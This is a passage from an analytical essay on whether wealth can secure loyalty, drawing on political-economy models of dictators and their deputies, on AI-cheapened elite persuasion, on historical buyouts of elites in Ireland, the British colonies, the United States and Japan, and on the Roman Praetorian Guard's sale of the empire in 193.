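The bottom row is close to the situation of the man in Rushkoff's story who had a dozen Navy SEALs on call. If he needs all twelve and cannot hire anyone from outside the compound to replace them, he is left with nothing under the formula. On this account, the men's worry about their guards makes sense. Guards are cheap in ordinary times because an employer can replace one within a week, and in a disaster he would no longer be able to.

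The political scientist Jessica Weeks objected in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that members of a small ruling group often owe their power to their own rank or ability, and would keep it if the leader fell. They have less to fear from his fall than the theory assumes, so their loyalty should cost more. The same applies to a minister with his own fortune, or an engineer whom competitors want to hire.

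### Able deputies

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a further problem, caused by a minister's ability. A ruler chooses a chief minister, the vizier, and a plotter later offers the vizier a reward for betraying the ruler. The plotter may be strong or weak, and a competent vizier is better at telling which.

Suppose half of all plotters are strong. A vizier gains 60 by helping a strong plotter and loses 100 by helping a weak one, whose plot fails. If he cannot tell them apart, he would lose 20 on average by accepting, so he always refuses. If he judges correctly with probability a, he gains 60a − 100(1 − a) on average by joining a plotter who looks strong to him, which is positive once a is above 62.5%. The judgement that makes him good at his job therefore also helps him decide when to betray the ruler. A vizier who is never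 wrong joins every strong plotter, or half of all plotters.

Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones with many enemies, often settle for mediocre but safe subordinates. Rewards and punishments have a limited effect, because the vizier has to trust the ruler to pay a reward after the danger is over, and a ruler who has been overthrown can't punish anybody. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls their model a "toy model", the kind that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. That seems right, since nobody can measure a vizier's a, and the 62.5% figure comes entirely from the invented payoffs.

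Later models change the source of the danger. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), the subordinate chooses how loyal to be in each period, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. His prospects without the dictator ought to matter a good deal, since a minister whom any successor would want to keep has little reason to stay loyal to a dictator who is in danger.

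In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a model he is writing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a deputy may seize power. A ruler who doubts that he could win a contest with his deputy does not appoint one. Gehlbach gives the example of Idi Amin of Uganda, who often acted as his own defence minister. A ruler also does without a deputy when the spoils of office are large, because they make a coup more tempting. Most rulers who do appoint a deputy choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very capable ruler can risk appointing a very capable deputy. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power.

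If this is right, a capable founder has less to fear from brilliant colleagues than a mediocre heir does. It also suggests that having more to lose makes a ruler trust people less, even when he can pay them more.

### Supporters who would refuse a better offer

In all these models, people support whoever they expect will leave them best off. Wintrobe's general leaves if the bribe is large enough, the coalition member if a challenger can guarantee him a place, and the vizier when the plotter is strong. They stay because they have good jobs that they're afraid to lose, so none of them is loyal in the strict sense.

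Real supporters sometimes believe in a cause or love the person they serve, and this is easy to add to the vizier's calculation. Suppose betraying the ruler would cause him shame or grief equivalent to a loss of 30. He then joins a plotter who looks strong only if 60a − 100(1 − a) is more than 30, which requires a to be above about 81%. If the shame or grief is equivalent to a loss of more than 60, he stays loyal even when he is sure the plot would succeed. A ruler can therefore employ a much abler deputy if the deputy is attached to him.

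This gives a wealthy payer a reason to care about loyalty even if he never faces a mutiny. An employer who assumes that everyone can be bought may surround himself with people too dull or too easily replaced to harm him, and get poor work as a result. Records of his security spending would not show that loss. The adjustment also suggests that Atatürk and İnönü may have trusted each other because they shared a cause. Someone using a model without shared causes would instead attribute their partnership to talent.

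But attachment is hard to verify. A calculating vizier has a strong incentive to imitate a devoted one, and Wintrobe's point about frightened generals applies to professions of love as much as to praise. Even a ruler who highly values real loyalty may reasonably buy loyalty instead, because he can at least see what he is getting.

### Paying the informed and persuading the rest

A ruler can pay guards and ministers individually, but a whole population is too large to pay this way. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) describes a dictator who survives by convincing the public that he is competent. Citizens cannot observe his competence directly, so they judge it from their living standards, state propaganda, and what a better-informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him.

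The dictator can prevent this by spending money on propaganda, media censorship, co-opting the informed elite, or police to put down an uprising. This money comes out of the budget that supports living standards, which the public also watches. If he spends too much on trying to look competent, living standards fall and the public thinks he is less competent.

Paying a small number of influential people to stay silent costs far less than buying the support of a large population. Giving $50,000 each to a thousand editors, academics and officials would cost $50 million. The same money split among ten million citizens would come to $5 each.

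Buying the silence of informed people helps a ruler only if the public mistakes that silence for a sign of his competence. Suppose citizens think a new ruler is as likely to be competent as not, and that informed people will criticise an incompetent one unless he has silenced them. If citizens believe that an incompetent ruler silences them one time in five, a year without criticism raises their confidence in him from 50% to 83%. If they believe he always does, their confidence stays at 50% and he has wasted his money. The payments therefore have to stay secret, or at least look like ordinary salaries and grants.

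*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) presents an earlier version of the model, in which an incompetent dictator can stay in power as long as the economy suffers no very large shock. Co-optation and censorship are substitutes, since the ruler does not need to censor an editor he has bought. Both make propaganda more effective because nobody contradicts it. The ruler uses violence against ordinary citizens only as a last resort.

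Some evidence suggests that real autocracies have moved in this direction. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, use their own dataset on methods of control and report a decline in violence among recent autocracies. In opinion polls, highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of their government than other citizens are, while in democracies they are more likely to approve of it. This fits a model in which the ruler deceives most citizens but not an informed minority. However, educated people might also dislike authoritarian rule however well it performed, so the polls don't establish the cause.

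The public in this model cares only about the ruler's competence. Guriev and Treisman deliberately leave out ideology, so nobody supports the ruler out of religious or national feeling or keeps admiring him after concluding that he governs badly. A ruler with devoted followers could survive a recession that would bring down the model's ruler.

The model is still useful for judging whether the wealthy neglect persuasion. When a tycoon pays experts to keep quiet, he is buying them off, but he is also making his advertising more convincing. It would therefore be a mistake to compare his spending on advertising with his payments to people as if the two were alternatives.

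### Public opinion as something to choose

The dictator in Guriev and Treisman's model wants the public to think well of him. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) considers an elite that wants public support for particular policies but doesn't yet know which ones it will want next year. He worries that AI could make persuasion so cheap that elites could choose public opinion rather than work around it. He models what an elite would do with cheaper persuasion, but experiments are needed to establish how persuasive AI is.

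The elite prefers one of two policies, depending on circumstances that change from year to year. It needs the support of at least half the public to carry out either one. Carrying out the policy it prefers is worth H to the elite. It can shift public opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%.

In an example with H = 1 and a cost of 10 times the square of the shift in support, 70% of the public supports the policy the elite wants this year, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next year. If it waits and then changes its mind, it will have to bring support down from 70% to 50%, at a cost of 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best plan is to spend a little now to reduce support for the policy it currently favours to about 64%. That still gives it a majority this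 year and makes a reversal next year cheaper.

Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". If a single elite moves opinion at all, it moves it towards an even split. Cheaper persuasion strengthens the effect. If persuasion cost four times as much in the example, the elite would leave support at 70% and accept that it might not get its way next year. Kunievsky's proof that lower costs lead to larger moves holds the future value of public opinion fixed, although cheaper persuasion would change that value too. His computer solutions allow it to change, and in them the elite also intervenes over a much wider range of opinion when costs fall.

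The result changes if a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy, will be in charge next year. This rival would pay up to 1 to get its way, which is enough to shift about 32% of the public, so it could reverse any majority below 82%. Starting from 70% support, the elite now in power does best to raise support to 82%, at a cost of about 0.13, so that its rival will not find it worthwhile to undo the policy. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Without a rival, the elite would have lowered support to 64%.

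This protection disappears when the cost of persuasion falls below 4 times the square of the shift, because the rival can then profitably overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's solutions for two elites over many periods, opinion then converges on an even split, as it does with one elite. When persuasion is expensive, rival elites may keep the public fairly united, each for its own reasons.

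Polarization here means how close opinion is to an even split, and people can divide evenly over a policy without hating one another. Kunievsky uses persuasion in a very broad sense. He does not specify how the elite moves opinion, and the methods he lists include schooling, propaganda, rewards for compliance and subsidies to pivotal groups. Some of these are ways of buying people off, so the model cannot show whether an elite with cheap AI would rely less on money. Kunievsky also does not assume that the elite is selfish. A government that wanted the best policy for everyone, and was unsure what that would be next year, would have the same reason to keep the public divided.

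Citizens are passive in the model. They neither notice that an elite is trying to persuade them nor organise campaigns of their own, and their convictions matter only because changing them costs whoever is in power. That cost is finite, even for complete agreement. At the original cost in the example, an elite could move the public from an even split to complete agreement for 2.5 times what one favourable policy is worth to it. If a third of the public held views that no campaign could change, no elite could raise support for the opposing policy above two-thirds, however cheap persuasion became.

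## Historical elites who were offered payment to give up power

The landowners in the invented example kept their army because the ruler could stop paying once they disbanded it. Real governments have faced similar doubts, and some have overcome them. Between 1800 and 1876, governments in Britain, the United States and Japan offered patrons of parliamentary seats, slave owners and hereditary warriors money to give up old privileges. Some of these groups could refuse and others could not, which affects how far each case counts as buying off.

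### Borough owners in Ireland

In 1799 Ireland had its own parliament in Dublin under the British crown. Many of the 300 members of its House of Commons sat for "pocket" boroughs, small towns where a patron, usually a landowner, chose the member. The patron could sell the seat or use it to win favours from the government. The British prime minister, William Pitt, wanted to merge this parliament with his own. According to EBSCO's *Act of Union (1800)*, Britain had to settle the upheaval in Ireland to win its war with France, and Pitt saw a union as the only way to do it. Ireland would keep only about a third of its seats, so many patrons would lose a valuable possession.

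In January 1799 the Irish House of Commons was so hostile to the plan that the government put it aside, according to The Irish Times' *A history of Ireland in 100 objects*. When the government tried again a year later, it offered the patrons compensation. An Irish statute granted £15,000 for each borough that lost its members, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation's summary. Five commissioners would handle the claims, and the money would come from the consolidated fund, the state's main account.

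Library Ireland's *The Union (1799-1800)* puts the total at £1,260,000, with £52,000 for one patron and £45,000 each for two others. It gives £15,000 as the price of a seat, not of a borough, but the statute is almost certainly right on this. Two hundred seats at that price would have cost £3 million, while £1,260,000 pays for exactly 84 boroughs. (The summary of the statute gives a lower total, £1,000,400.)

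The government also spent £32,336 of secret service money on votes when the law allowed £5,000, handed out peerages and pensions, and dismissed office-holders who opposed the union. On 6 February 1800 the House voted for union by 158 to 115.

Historians still disagree about how much of this was bribery. Library Ireland's *State of Ireland during the Eighteenth Century* quotes W. E. H. Lecky, himself a unionist, who called the union as the government carried it "a crime of the deepest turpitude". According to History Ireland's *An Act of Power & Corruption*, G. C. Bolton went back to the primary sources in 1966 and concluded that bribery played at most a very minor part. He thought that borough compensation, patronage and the question of Catholic rights mattered far more.

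The sums support Bolton, at least on the direct purchase of votes. The compensation was 39 times the secret service money, and the statute's title ties it to the loss of a borough and doesn't mention how the patron had voted. The compensation gave a patron less reason to fight the union, but it wasn't payment for supporting it.

The government did not trust everyone it was paying. It planned to win over Lord Ely, a wavering peer, with a marquessate and a British peerage. But Lord Cornwallis, who governed Ireland for the crown, thought it highly imprudent to reward Ely before the union had passed, according to Library Ireland's *The Union (2)*. The borough compensation avoided this difficulty because it gave patrons a legal claim on public money only if the union went through.

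The government added the cost to the Irish national debt, so Ireland paid. The patrons never got their boroughs back, and the union lasted until most of Ireland left it in 1922. Many Catholics had supported the union in the hope of winning the right to sit in parliament, but they had to wait until 1829 because no statute promised it and George III refused to allow it.

### Slave owners in the British colonies

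In 1833 the British Parliament passed a law to free more than 800,000 enslaved people. The owners stood to lose their workforce and what the law treated as their property. They received £20 million, which Anson and Bennett (2022) describe in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition.

The compensation was about 40% of government spending that year, which Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* puts at £48.8 million. It came to up to £25 for each person freed. Adjusted only for inflation, the compensation would be about £2.4 billion today, but that understates the burden because the economy has grown much faster than prices. The government raised the money through loans, and the Bank of England administered the payments.

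The owners also received labour. According to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024), only children under six became free at once. Everyone else had to serve an "apprenticeship" of up to six more years, working unpaid for their former owners. The enslaved people received no compensation.

Refusing was risky for the owners because Parliament could legislate for the colonies without their agreement, and this was the first House of Commons elected since the Reform Act of 1832. Enslaved people in Jamaica had also staged a large revolt at the end of 1831, so an owner who held out might lose everything in another revolt. But the owners still had enough influence in London to get a high price.

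The settlement held, although some estate owners complained about the process in papers reproduced in The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*. Owners kept the money but lost some of the promised labour, because apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838, two years before the longest terms were due to finish. We would expect this difference from the commitment problem, since Parliament would have had to seize the money back from thousands of people, whereas apprenticeship lasted only as long as the authorities kept forcing people to work.

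### Lincoln's offers and the District of Columbia

In November 1861, early in the American Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln drafted a law ending slavery that he hoped Delaware would pass. Delaware was a slave state that had stayed in the Union, with only 1,798 enslaved people. *History for the day* (2012), a blog post by Ricorant, quotes the draft, under which the federal government would pay the state $719,200 in 6% bonds, in five annual instalments, if Congress first committed by law to paying.

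Lincoln's offer to Delaware came to $400 for each enslaved person. He defended the price the following year in a letter to a senator, reprinted by Teaching American History as *Letter to James A. McDougal*. He wrote that the war was costing $2 million a day, so freeing Delaware's slaves would cost less than half a day of fighting. At the same price, the government could free all 432,622 enslaved people in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia for about $173 million, less than the cost of 87 days of war.

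Delaware never passed the law. According to the book *Big Enough to Be Inconsistent*, quoted on the political blog Delaware Liberal (2008), the state had no significant economic stake in slavery, but many of its people feared that freed black people would claim equal rights. The book reports that Lincoln's terms offered $500 a person and would have let slavery continue in some form until 1893, but even such gradual change was too much for Delaware.

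Lincoln then widened the offer on 6 March 1862, when he asked Congress to promise money to any state that adopted gradual abolition, which no earlier president had proposed, according to Civil War Months' *Introducing Compensated Emancipation* (2022). Civil War Encyclopedia's *Antislavery Measures of the 37th and 38th Congresses* records that in July a House committee reported a bill to give six named states thirty-year bonds equal to the total value of their slaves. None of the border states accepted.

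Slave owners in the border states had little reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Lincoln had always insisted that emancipation should be voluntary as well as paid for, according to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation*. When General John Frémont declared the slaves of disloyal owners in Missouri free, Lincoln overruled him. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Border States* describes how this enraged antislavery politicians. It must also have reassured slave owners. Lincoln was already drafting the Emancipation Proclamation while he was appealing to the border states, but it would apply only to areas in rebellion. The owners were right that he would leave them alone for the time being, but by the end of 1865 slavery had ended everywhere in the country and they had received nothing.

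In the District of Columbia, by contrast, Congress could legislate without any state's consent. Civil War Months' *The District Emancipation Act* (2022) explains that southern opposition had defeated earlier attempts to abolish slavery there, including a bill Lincoln drafted in 1849. By 1862 most southern members had left Congress because their states had seceded, and an emancipation bill passed that April. The law, reproduced in U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The District of Columbia Compensated Emancipation Act of 1862*, immediately freed about 3,000 people. It let loyal owners claim compensation from the Treasury, up to an average of $300 for each person freed. This was $100 less than Lincoln had offered Delaware, and Congress did not ask the District's owners whether they would accept it.

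### Paying people for a wrong

The moral objection to paying slave owners is that it rewards people for doing wrong and leaves their victims with nothing. In the British colonies, part of the owners' compensation was the victims' own labor, through years of unpaid apprenticeship. The law for the District of Columbia did offer freed people up to $100 each, but only if they emigrated.

Compensation can also seem to confirm that the owner had a right to what he is losing. The British Act, as quoted by Full Fact, compensated those "at present entitled to the Services of the Slaves". An owner paid on those terms has no particular reason to think he did anything wrong. Draper's *The Price of Emancipation* quotes the English socialist H. M. Hyndman, who wrote as late as 1911 that the big plantations of his grandfather's time were by no means bad places for the people enslaved there. People who expect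 the state to buy out abusive privileges also have more reason to acquire them and to hold out for a better price.

The usual reply is that payment avoided something worse, either war or a long delay. Lincoln made the best-known version of this argument. He believed that if the border states began to free their slaves, the war would end more than 87 days sooner, which would save more money than compensating the slaveholders would cost. The border states refused, so his prediction was never tested.

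In the British case, the realistic alternative to compensation was a delay in abolition rather than a war, because a few thousand planters who relied on British troops to put down slave revolts could hardly have fought Britain. If compensation brought abolition forward by even five years, it spared hundreds of thousands of people years of slavery. That seems a good enough reason to have paid the owners, if Parliament would not have acted otherwise. But the enslaved people received nothing, and the need to overcome the owners' resistance doesn't justify that. Parliament could have compensated them as well, or divided the £20 million between them and the owners.

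### The samurai and their bonds

Japan's samurai were a much larger elite than the Irish patrons or the slave owners. They made up about 400,000 households, or nearly 5% of the population. Originally warriors, most had become officials living on hereditary stipends from their local lords, the daimyo. In 1868 a group of lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and set up a central government in the emperor's name. Yamada (2021) reports in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* that stipends took more than 30% of that government's yearly spending, which left too little for its plans to build up industry and the army.

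The government dealt with the lords first. Before it abolished their domains in 1871, it took command of three domains' armies in case the others rebelled. It also gave the lords pensions and places in a new peerage, and let them keep their private assets. All of them complied, which surprised the government. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and Yamada, following the historian Hiroki Ochiai, argues that many lords were glad to be rid of the debt. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, adds that an earlier reform, which set a lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue, often raised that income.

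Ordinary samurai got worse terms. By 1871, reforms had cut stipends by 38% overall. From December 1873, the government let samurai with small stipends exchange them for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. A year later it extended the offer to everyone. About 95,000 accepted. Many were so poor that they immediately spent the money on living costs, and the government ended the scheme in 1875.

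In August 1876 the Japanese government made it compulsory for samurai to give up their stipends in exchange for payment, and it paid only in bonds. *The Samurai Bond*, by Basco and Tang, sets out the full terms, which were proportionately more generous to the poor. Someone with a stipend of 70,000 yen a year or more received bonds worth five years' income at 5% interest, which yielded a quarter of his former income. Someone with a stipend of 20 yen received bonds worth fourteen years' income, or 280 yen, at 7%. These yielded 19.60 yen a year, almost as much as the stipend.

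Even so, most samurai could not live on the interest. By Nakamura's figures, the largest group of bondholders, about 262,000 people, received an average of 415 yen each. The interest came to about 8 sen (hundredths of a yen) a day, when a labourer earned 24. The top 519 recipients, mostly former lords, received an average of more than 60,000 yen each. Nakamura calculates that the government cancelled more than 60% of the value of the stipends, including the earlier cuts, so he regards the settlement as close to abolition without compensation.

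The total was still enormous for the state. Nakamura puts the 1876 bonds at 174 million yen, nearly three times the government's working budget. Basco and Tang include the earlier voluntary exchanges and give 210 million yen, which they put at six times government revenue and nearly half of national income. The government could not have paid this in cash. Bonds let it spread the cost over thirty years, and it redeemed the last of them in 1906. It paid the full amount it had promised in yen, but inflation after 1877 reduced the bonds' value.

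Some samurai resisted this violently. In March 1876 the government had banned almost everyone except soldiers and police from carrying swords, and three small revolts broke out in October, two months after the order on stipends, according to Weapons and Warfare's *A more "romantic" end…*. The first involved about two hundred men. More than 30,000 former samurai joined the much more serious Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, in the south-west, under Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the new regime. The government's army defeated them, and the government did not restore the stipends.

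### Why some offers worked and others failed

The size of the payment did not decide the outcome. Delaware turned down $400 per slave, while the District of Columbia's law took effect at $300 or less. Delaware should have been one of the easiest cases, because it had few slaves, they mattered little to its economy, and the federal government could easily afford to pay for them.

The failure of Lincoln's offer does not show that Delaware's slave owners were indifferent to money, because the decision lay with a legislature that answered mainly to white voters, most of whom owned no slaves. The offer would have paid these voters nothing, and they feared losing their position above their black neighbours. Doubling the price would have made the owners richer without giving anyone else a reason to agree.

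Ireland is better evidence that the size of a payment matters. The same House of Commons that blocked the union in 1799 approved it about a year later, after the government had offered compensation. But by then the government had also created peers, dismissed opponents and bought votes, so the change can't be attributed to compensation alone.

The outcomes match the credibility of the threat more closely than the size of the payment. Parliament could abolish colonial slavery, Congress could abolish it in the District, and the Japanese government had an army ready before it announced its reforms. In the border states, Lincoln had no legal power to free the slaves of loyal owners and had shown he did not want to use force. In terms of the earlier formulas, these owners saw almost no risk in refusing, so their price stayed high.

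Britain doesn't fully fit this pattern, because it had full legal power over colonial slavery and still paid slave owners 40% of a year's budget. The government needed votes in Parliament to use that power, and the slave owners had allies there. Ireland is the other exception, because its patrons could refuse and had already done so once. That makes it the clearest successful case of buying off an elite. Elsewhere, the money mostly reduced resistance to something the government could have imposed.

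Doubts about whether the government would pay seem to have mattered less. Statutes and public funds backed the Irish and British payments, and Lincoln's draft for Delaware would have taken effect only once Congress had promised the money by law. The objection that historians report from Delaware concerned race, though a cautious slaveholder might also have worried about the bonds of a government fighting a civil war.

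The samurai are the best test of whether status and a way of life matter more than income. When bonds replaced samurai stipends in 1876, the most generous terms in Japan went to Kagoshima, the prefecture where the Satsuma Rebellion began. According to Nakamura, 92% of a special class of bonds went there. These bonds were worth ten years' stipend and paid 10% interest, so the annual interest equalled the old stipend. The worst revolt therefore began in a place where many samurai had lost no income in the 1876 conversion.

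This is limited evidence. The average bond of this kind was only 265 yen, which brought in far less than a family needed. The government may also have offered Kagoshima better terms because it already feared a revolt there, in which case the rebellion might have been larger without them.

Saigō's own record is stronger evidence. In 1872, as a leading member of the government, he enthusiastically supported a plan to cut samurai stipends by a third and exchange the rest for bonds worth six years' income at 10% interest. On average, this would have left samurai with about 40% of their previous income, well below what most got in 1876. He resigned in 1873 when his colleagues blocked an invasion of Korea. Since he had supported harsher terms, he is unlikely to have gone to war over the terms of the 1876 bonds, though many of his followers may have been angrier about money than he was.

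However, concern for status did not always lead to resistance. In *The Samurai Disestablished*, Sakeda and Akita describe Abei Iwane, a former samurai in Fukushima who petitioned in 1874 to give up his stipend. He was "overjoyed" by the government's policy because he thought that living on unearned income was debilitating and that samurai would regain their dignity by working. The governor kept obstructing him, probably out of concern for the families who would be left poor, and Abei wrote angry letters until the governor gave in. Only 10% to 20% of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends.

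Yamada argues that the government kept the peace largely by giving capable samurai a new place in society. About 30% of former samurai found work with the new state, where they at first held nearly 80% of the jobs. Others became teachers or set up businesses with government loans. This gave them an income and a new source of pride, and it deprived any rebellion of many possible leaders. The vast majority of samurai never joined one. Co-opting samurai with government jobs may have done more than the bonds to prevent a larger war.

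The peerages in Ireland and Japan worked in a similar way. Unlike real authority, a title costs a government almost nothing to create, though each new one slightly devalues the others. An elite that cares about status may therefore be cheaper to win over than one that cares only about money, if the payer can offer a respectable position. Lincoln had no such position to offer Delaware's white voters, because the status they wanted to keep depended on other people having less.

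The table compares the terms and results of the offers.

| | Ireland, 1800 | British colonies, 1833 | Delaware and the border states, 1861–62 | District of Columbia, 1862 | Japan, 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the elite would lose | Control of parliamentary boroughs | Enslaved workers | Enslaved workers | Enslaved workers | Hereditary stipends |
| Sum and form | About £1.26 million from public funds, at £15,000 a borough | £20 million, plus up to six years of unpaid labour | For Delaware, $719,200 in 6% bonds, by instalments | Up to $300 a person on average, from the Treasury | 174 million yen in bonds |
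| Relative size | 39 times the secret service money spent on votes | About 40% of a year's government spending | Less than half a day's war costs for Delaware, 87 days' for all the border states and the District | At most three-quarters of the Delaware price per person | Nearly three times the government's working budget |
| Threat behind the offer | Dismissal from office | Abolition without the owners' consent, or another revolt | Very weak | Abolition without the owners' consent | A compulsory order with an army behind it |
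| Who guaranteed payment | The Irish state, by statute | The British state, by statute | Congress, if it agreed | The US Treasury, by statute | The Japanese government |
| Result | Held, with Ireland bearing the cost | Slavery ended, but the unpaid labour stopped early | Refused; slavery ended by 1865 without payment | Held | Held after several revolts; inflation reduced the value of the bonds |

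## Historical elites whose wealth did not protect them

In the cases above, governments offered elites money to give something up. Some wealthy people have relied on their own money to protect what they had and lost it anyway. The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses*, written in the 1510s, that rulers should expect this.

### Machiavelli on gold and iron

In the chapter *Contrary to the vulgar opinion, money is not the sinews of war* (Standard Ebooks), Machiavelli argues that a ruler who measures his strength by his treasury deceives himself, because gold alone won't get him good soldiers, who could easily obtain gold for him.

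Part of his case is that treasure attracts attackers. When Croesus, the king of Lydia, showed off his riches, the Athenian Solon told him that men make war with iron, so someone with more iron could take his gold. A king of Macedonia showed his gold and silver to envoys from a tribe of Gauls, hoping to frighten them. The Gauls had been ready to make peace, but they broke off the talks and ruined him to get the treasure. The men in Rushkoff's story who considered locking up the food supply had a similar problem, since the guards could see from the lock that the food was worth taking.

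Machiavelli's evidence that money cannot secure good soldiers is weaker. He lists rich rulers who lost, such as Darius of Persia against Alexander, but leaves out those who won. The story behind the saying he attacks, that money is the sinews of war, also counts against him. A king of Sparta, short of money and afraid that his soldiers would desert, fought a battle he could have put off, and lost. Had he waited a few days, he would have heard that Alexander was dead and might have won without fighting. Machiavelli replies that hunger or the approach of enemy reinforcements can also force a commander to fight. That is true, but it shows only that an army needs other things as well as money. He concedes that money is necessary "in a secondary place".

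He doesn't recommend popularity as a substitute either. Like money and mountains, the goodwill of subjects adds to a ruler's strength only if the ruler already has an army of his own. People cannot stay faithful for long, he thinks, to a ruler who can't defend them. A ruler needs an army he can depend on, but the chapter says little about how to make soldiers dependable. In AD 193 a rich Roman tried to do it mainly with money.

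### The sale of the Roman Empire

The Praetorian Guard was the emperor's bodyguard and the main armed force in the city of Rome. After conspirators murdered the emperor Commodus, the guard accepted an elderly senator, Pertinax, who promised each man 12,000 sesterces. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (1927 translation), the treasury held only a million sesterces, so Pertinax sold Commodus's statues, weapons and horses and paid the guards in full, but they killed him 87 days into his reign.

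The Praetorian guards resented the emperor Pertinax more for restricting their conduct than over money. He had stopped them from plundering and, according to Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 translation), forbidden them to carry axes or strike people in the street. About two hundred guards broke into the palace. Dio, a senator at the time, thought the night guard and the cavalry could probably have killed them, but no soldier barred their way and the porters opened the doors. Only Eclectus, who had helped make Pertinax emperor, stayed to defend him, and both were killed.

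Two men then wanted the throne. Sulpicianus, Pertinax's father-in-law, was already inside the guards' camp, and Didius Julianus, a wealthy former consul, stood at the gate. Dio describes soldiers carrying offers from one to the other until the bidding reached 20,000 sesterces a man. The guards chose Julianus after he raised it by 5,000 in a single bid, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. He had also warned them that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax and, according to Herodian, promised to restore the powers they had enjoyed under Commodus.

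Some historians have doubted that the empire was auctioned to Julianus. A reference entry reproduced by Perseids answers one of them, Niebuhr, by pointing out that Dio was in Rome and attended the senate that night. But Dio was not at the camp, and by his own account he had often proved Julianus guilty of offences in court. Dio writes that the empire changed hands "just as if" in a market, while Herodian has guards with loud voices announce the sale from the wall. According to Roman Empire Times' *The Imperial Auction*, Appelbaum (2007), in *Another Look at the Assassination of Pertinax and the Accession of Julianus*, takes the auction to be Dio's metaphor, which Herodian turned into a scene. That seems likely, but even Appelbaum accepts that Julianus and his rival made competing offers of money.

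The ancient writers also disagree about whether Julianus paid. Herodian writes that Julianus had lied about his wealth, found the treasury empty and enraged the guards by breaking his promise. *The Life of Didius Julianus* (ToposText, 1921) claims instead that he promised 25,000 sesterces and gave 30,000. This biography is part of the *Historia Augusta*, which the historian Inge Mennen treats as a mixture of reliable information, anecdote and invention, according to a 2012 review of her book *Power and Status in the Roman Empire, AD 193-284*. But Herodian is not much more reliable, because he was a child in 193. Birley, in *The Coups d’Etat of the Year 193*, considers the sources for that year scarcer and poorer than those for the civil wars after Nero.

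According to Herodian, the guards abandoned a man who had cheated them, so we can't know from his account what they would have done if the man had paid. The biographer says they abandoned him even though he had paid them a fifth more than the agreed price.

The guards had good reason to do so in either case. Three provincial governors, each with three legions, were now competing for the throne, and the nearest, Septimius Severus, was marching on Rome. The guards had grown soft, and the biographer writes that guards hired substitutes to do their duties. Dio remembers laughing at the preparations, in which sailors could not drill and elephants threw off their drivers. Severus wrote to the guards that they would come to no harm if they handed over Pertinax's killers and kept the peace. A bonus would be worth little to them if they were killed before they could spend it, and they accepted his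 offer, which cost him nothing. The senate condemned Julianus to death, and he died after 66 days in power.

Severus used money too. Herodian describes him handing it out to his troops and making lavish promises in neighbouring provinces. But he also slept in an ordinary tent, ate what his men ate, and told them he was marching to avenge Pertinax, whom many of them had admired as a commander. Herodian thinks this motive was a pretence. No one can separate the effects of the pay, the shared hardship and the cause, and Severus also had a much larger army, so his victory is not evidence that loyalty beats money.

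The two men also made similar offers to rivals, but only Severus's worked. He named Albinus, the governor of Britain, as Caesar, or junior emperor, and Albinus stayed in Britain because he believed he would share power. Julianus had the senate offer Severus a share of the empire, but Severus refused. He had little reason to accept, since he was about to take all of it.

Julianus had no more success paying ordinary Romans. Dio reports that when he promised a hostile crowd money, they shouted that they did not want it and would not take it. Refusing a bribe is easier in an angry crowd than alone. Julianus ordered soldiers to kill those nearest. The crowd seized weapons, occupied the Circus for a night and a day without food, and called for Niger, the governor of Syria, to rescue them, before going home exhausted. They could not remove Julianus themselves, but Herodian writes that news of their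 shouting encouraged Niger to claim the throne. Julianus's biographer gives a different account, in which swords and promises of gold together dispersed a crowd.

Julianus misjudged his position, though perhaps not through a simple faith in money. He had commanded a legion and defeated German tribes, so he knew what armies could do. According to the biographer, he feared the army in Syria and sent a centurion to murder Niger, but did not suspect Severus until Severus revolted. Severus had the strongest army, and Julianus had bought only the soldiers nearest to him. Other rich senators made no bid. Herodian credits them with a sense of shame, but they may simply have seen the danger.

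### What happened to the senators

People who doubt that money will protect today's rich when powerful AI arrives sometimes tell a longer Roman story, in which senators grew rich at the expense of small farmers and left the fighting to outsiders, who eventually replaced them. Herodian supports part of this. He writes that Augustus, the first emperor, relieved the Italians of bearing arms and put paid soldiers on the frontiers. When Severus arrived two centuries later, the towns of Italy opened their gates because nobody there could fight him.

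The third century also partly fits the story, because military crises forced emperors to rely on professional officers from the equestrian order, the rank below the senators. These officers took over the top commands, and from the middle of the century some of them became emperors. But Mennen's study of individual careers shows that senators kept their social standing, their privileged position in Italy and the government of provinces that had no large armies. *Warmongers v Senators in the Third Century* (rogueclassicism, 2010), a reprinted press release on her research, adds that some senators gained power in legal, administrative and financial posts. Emperors also admitted high-ranking officers to the senatorial order, including some who had displaced senators.

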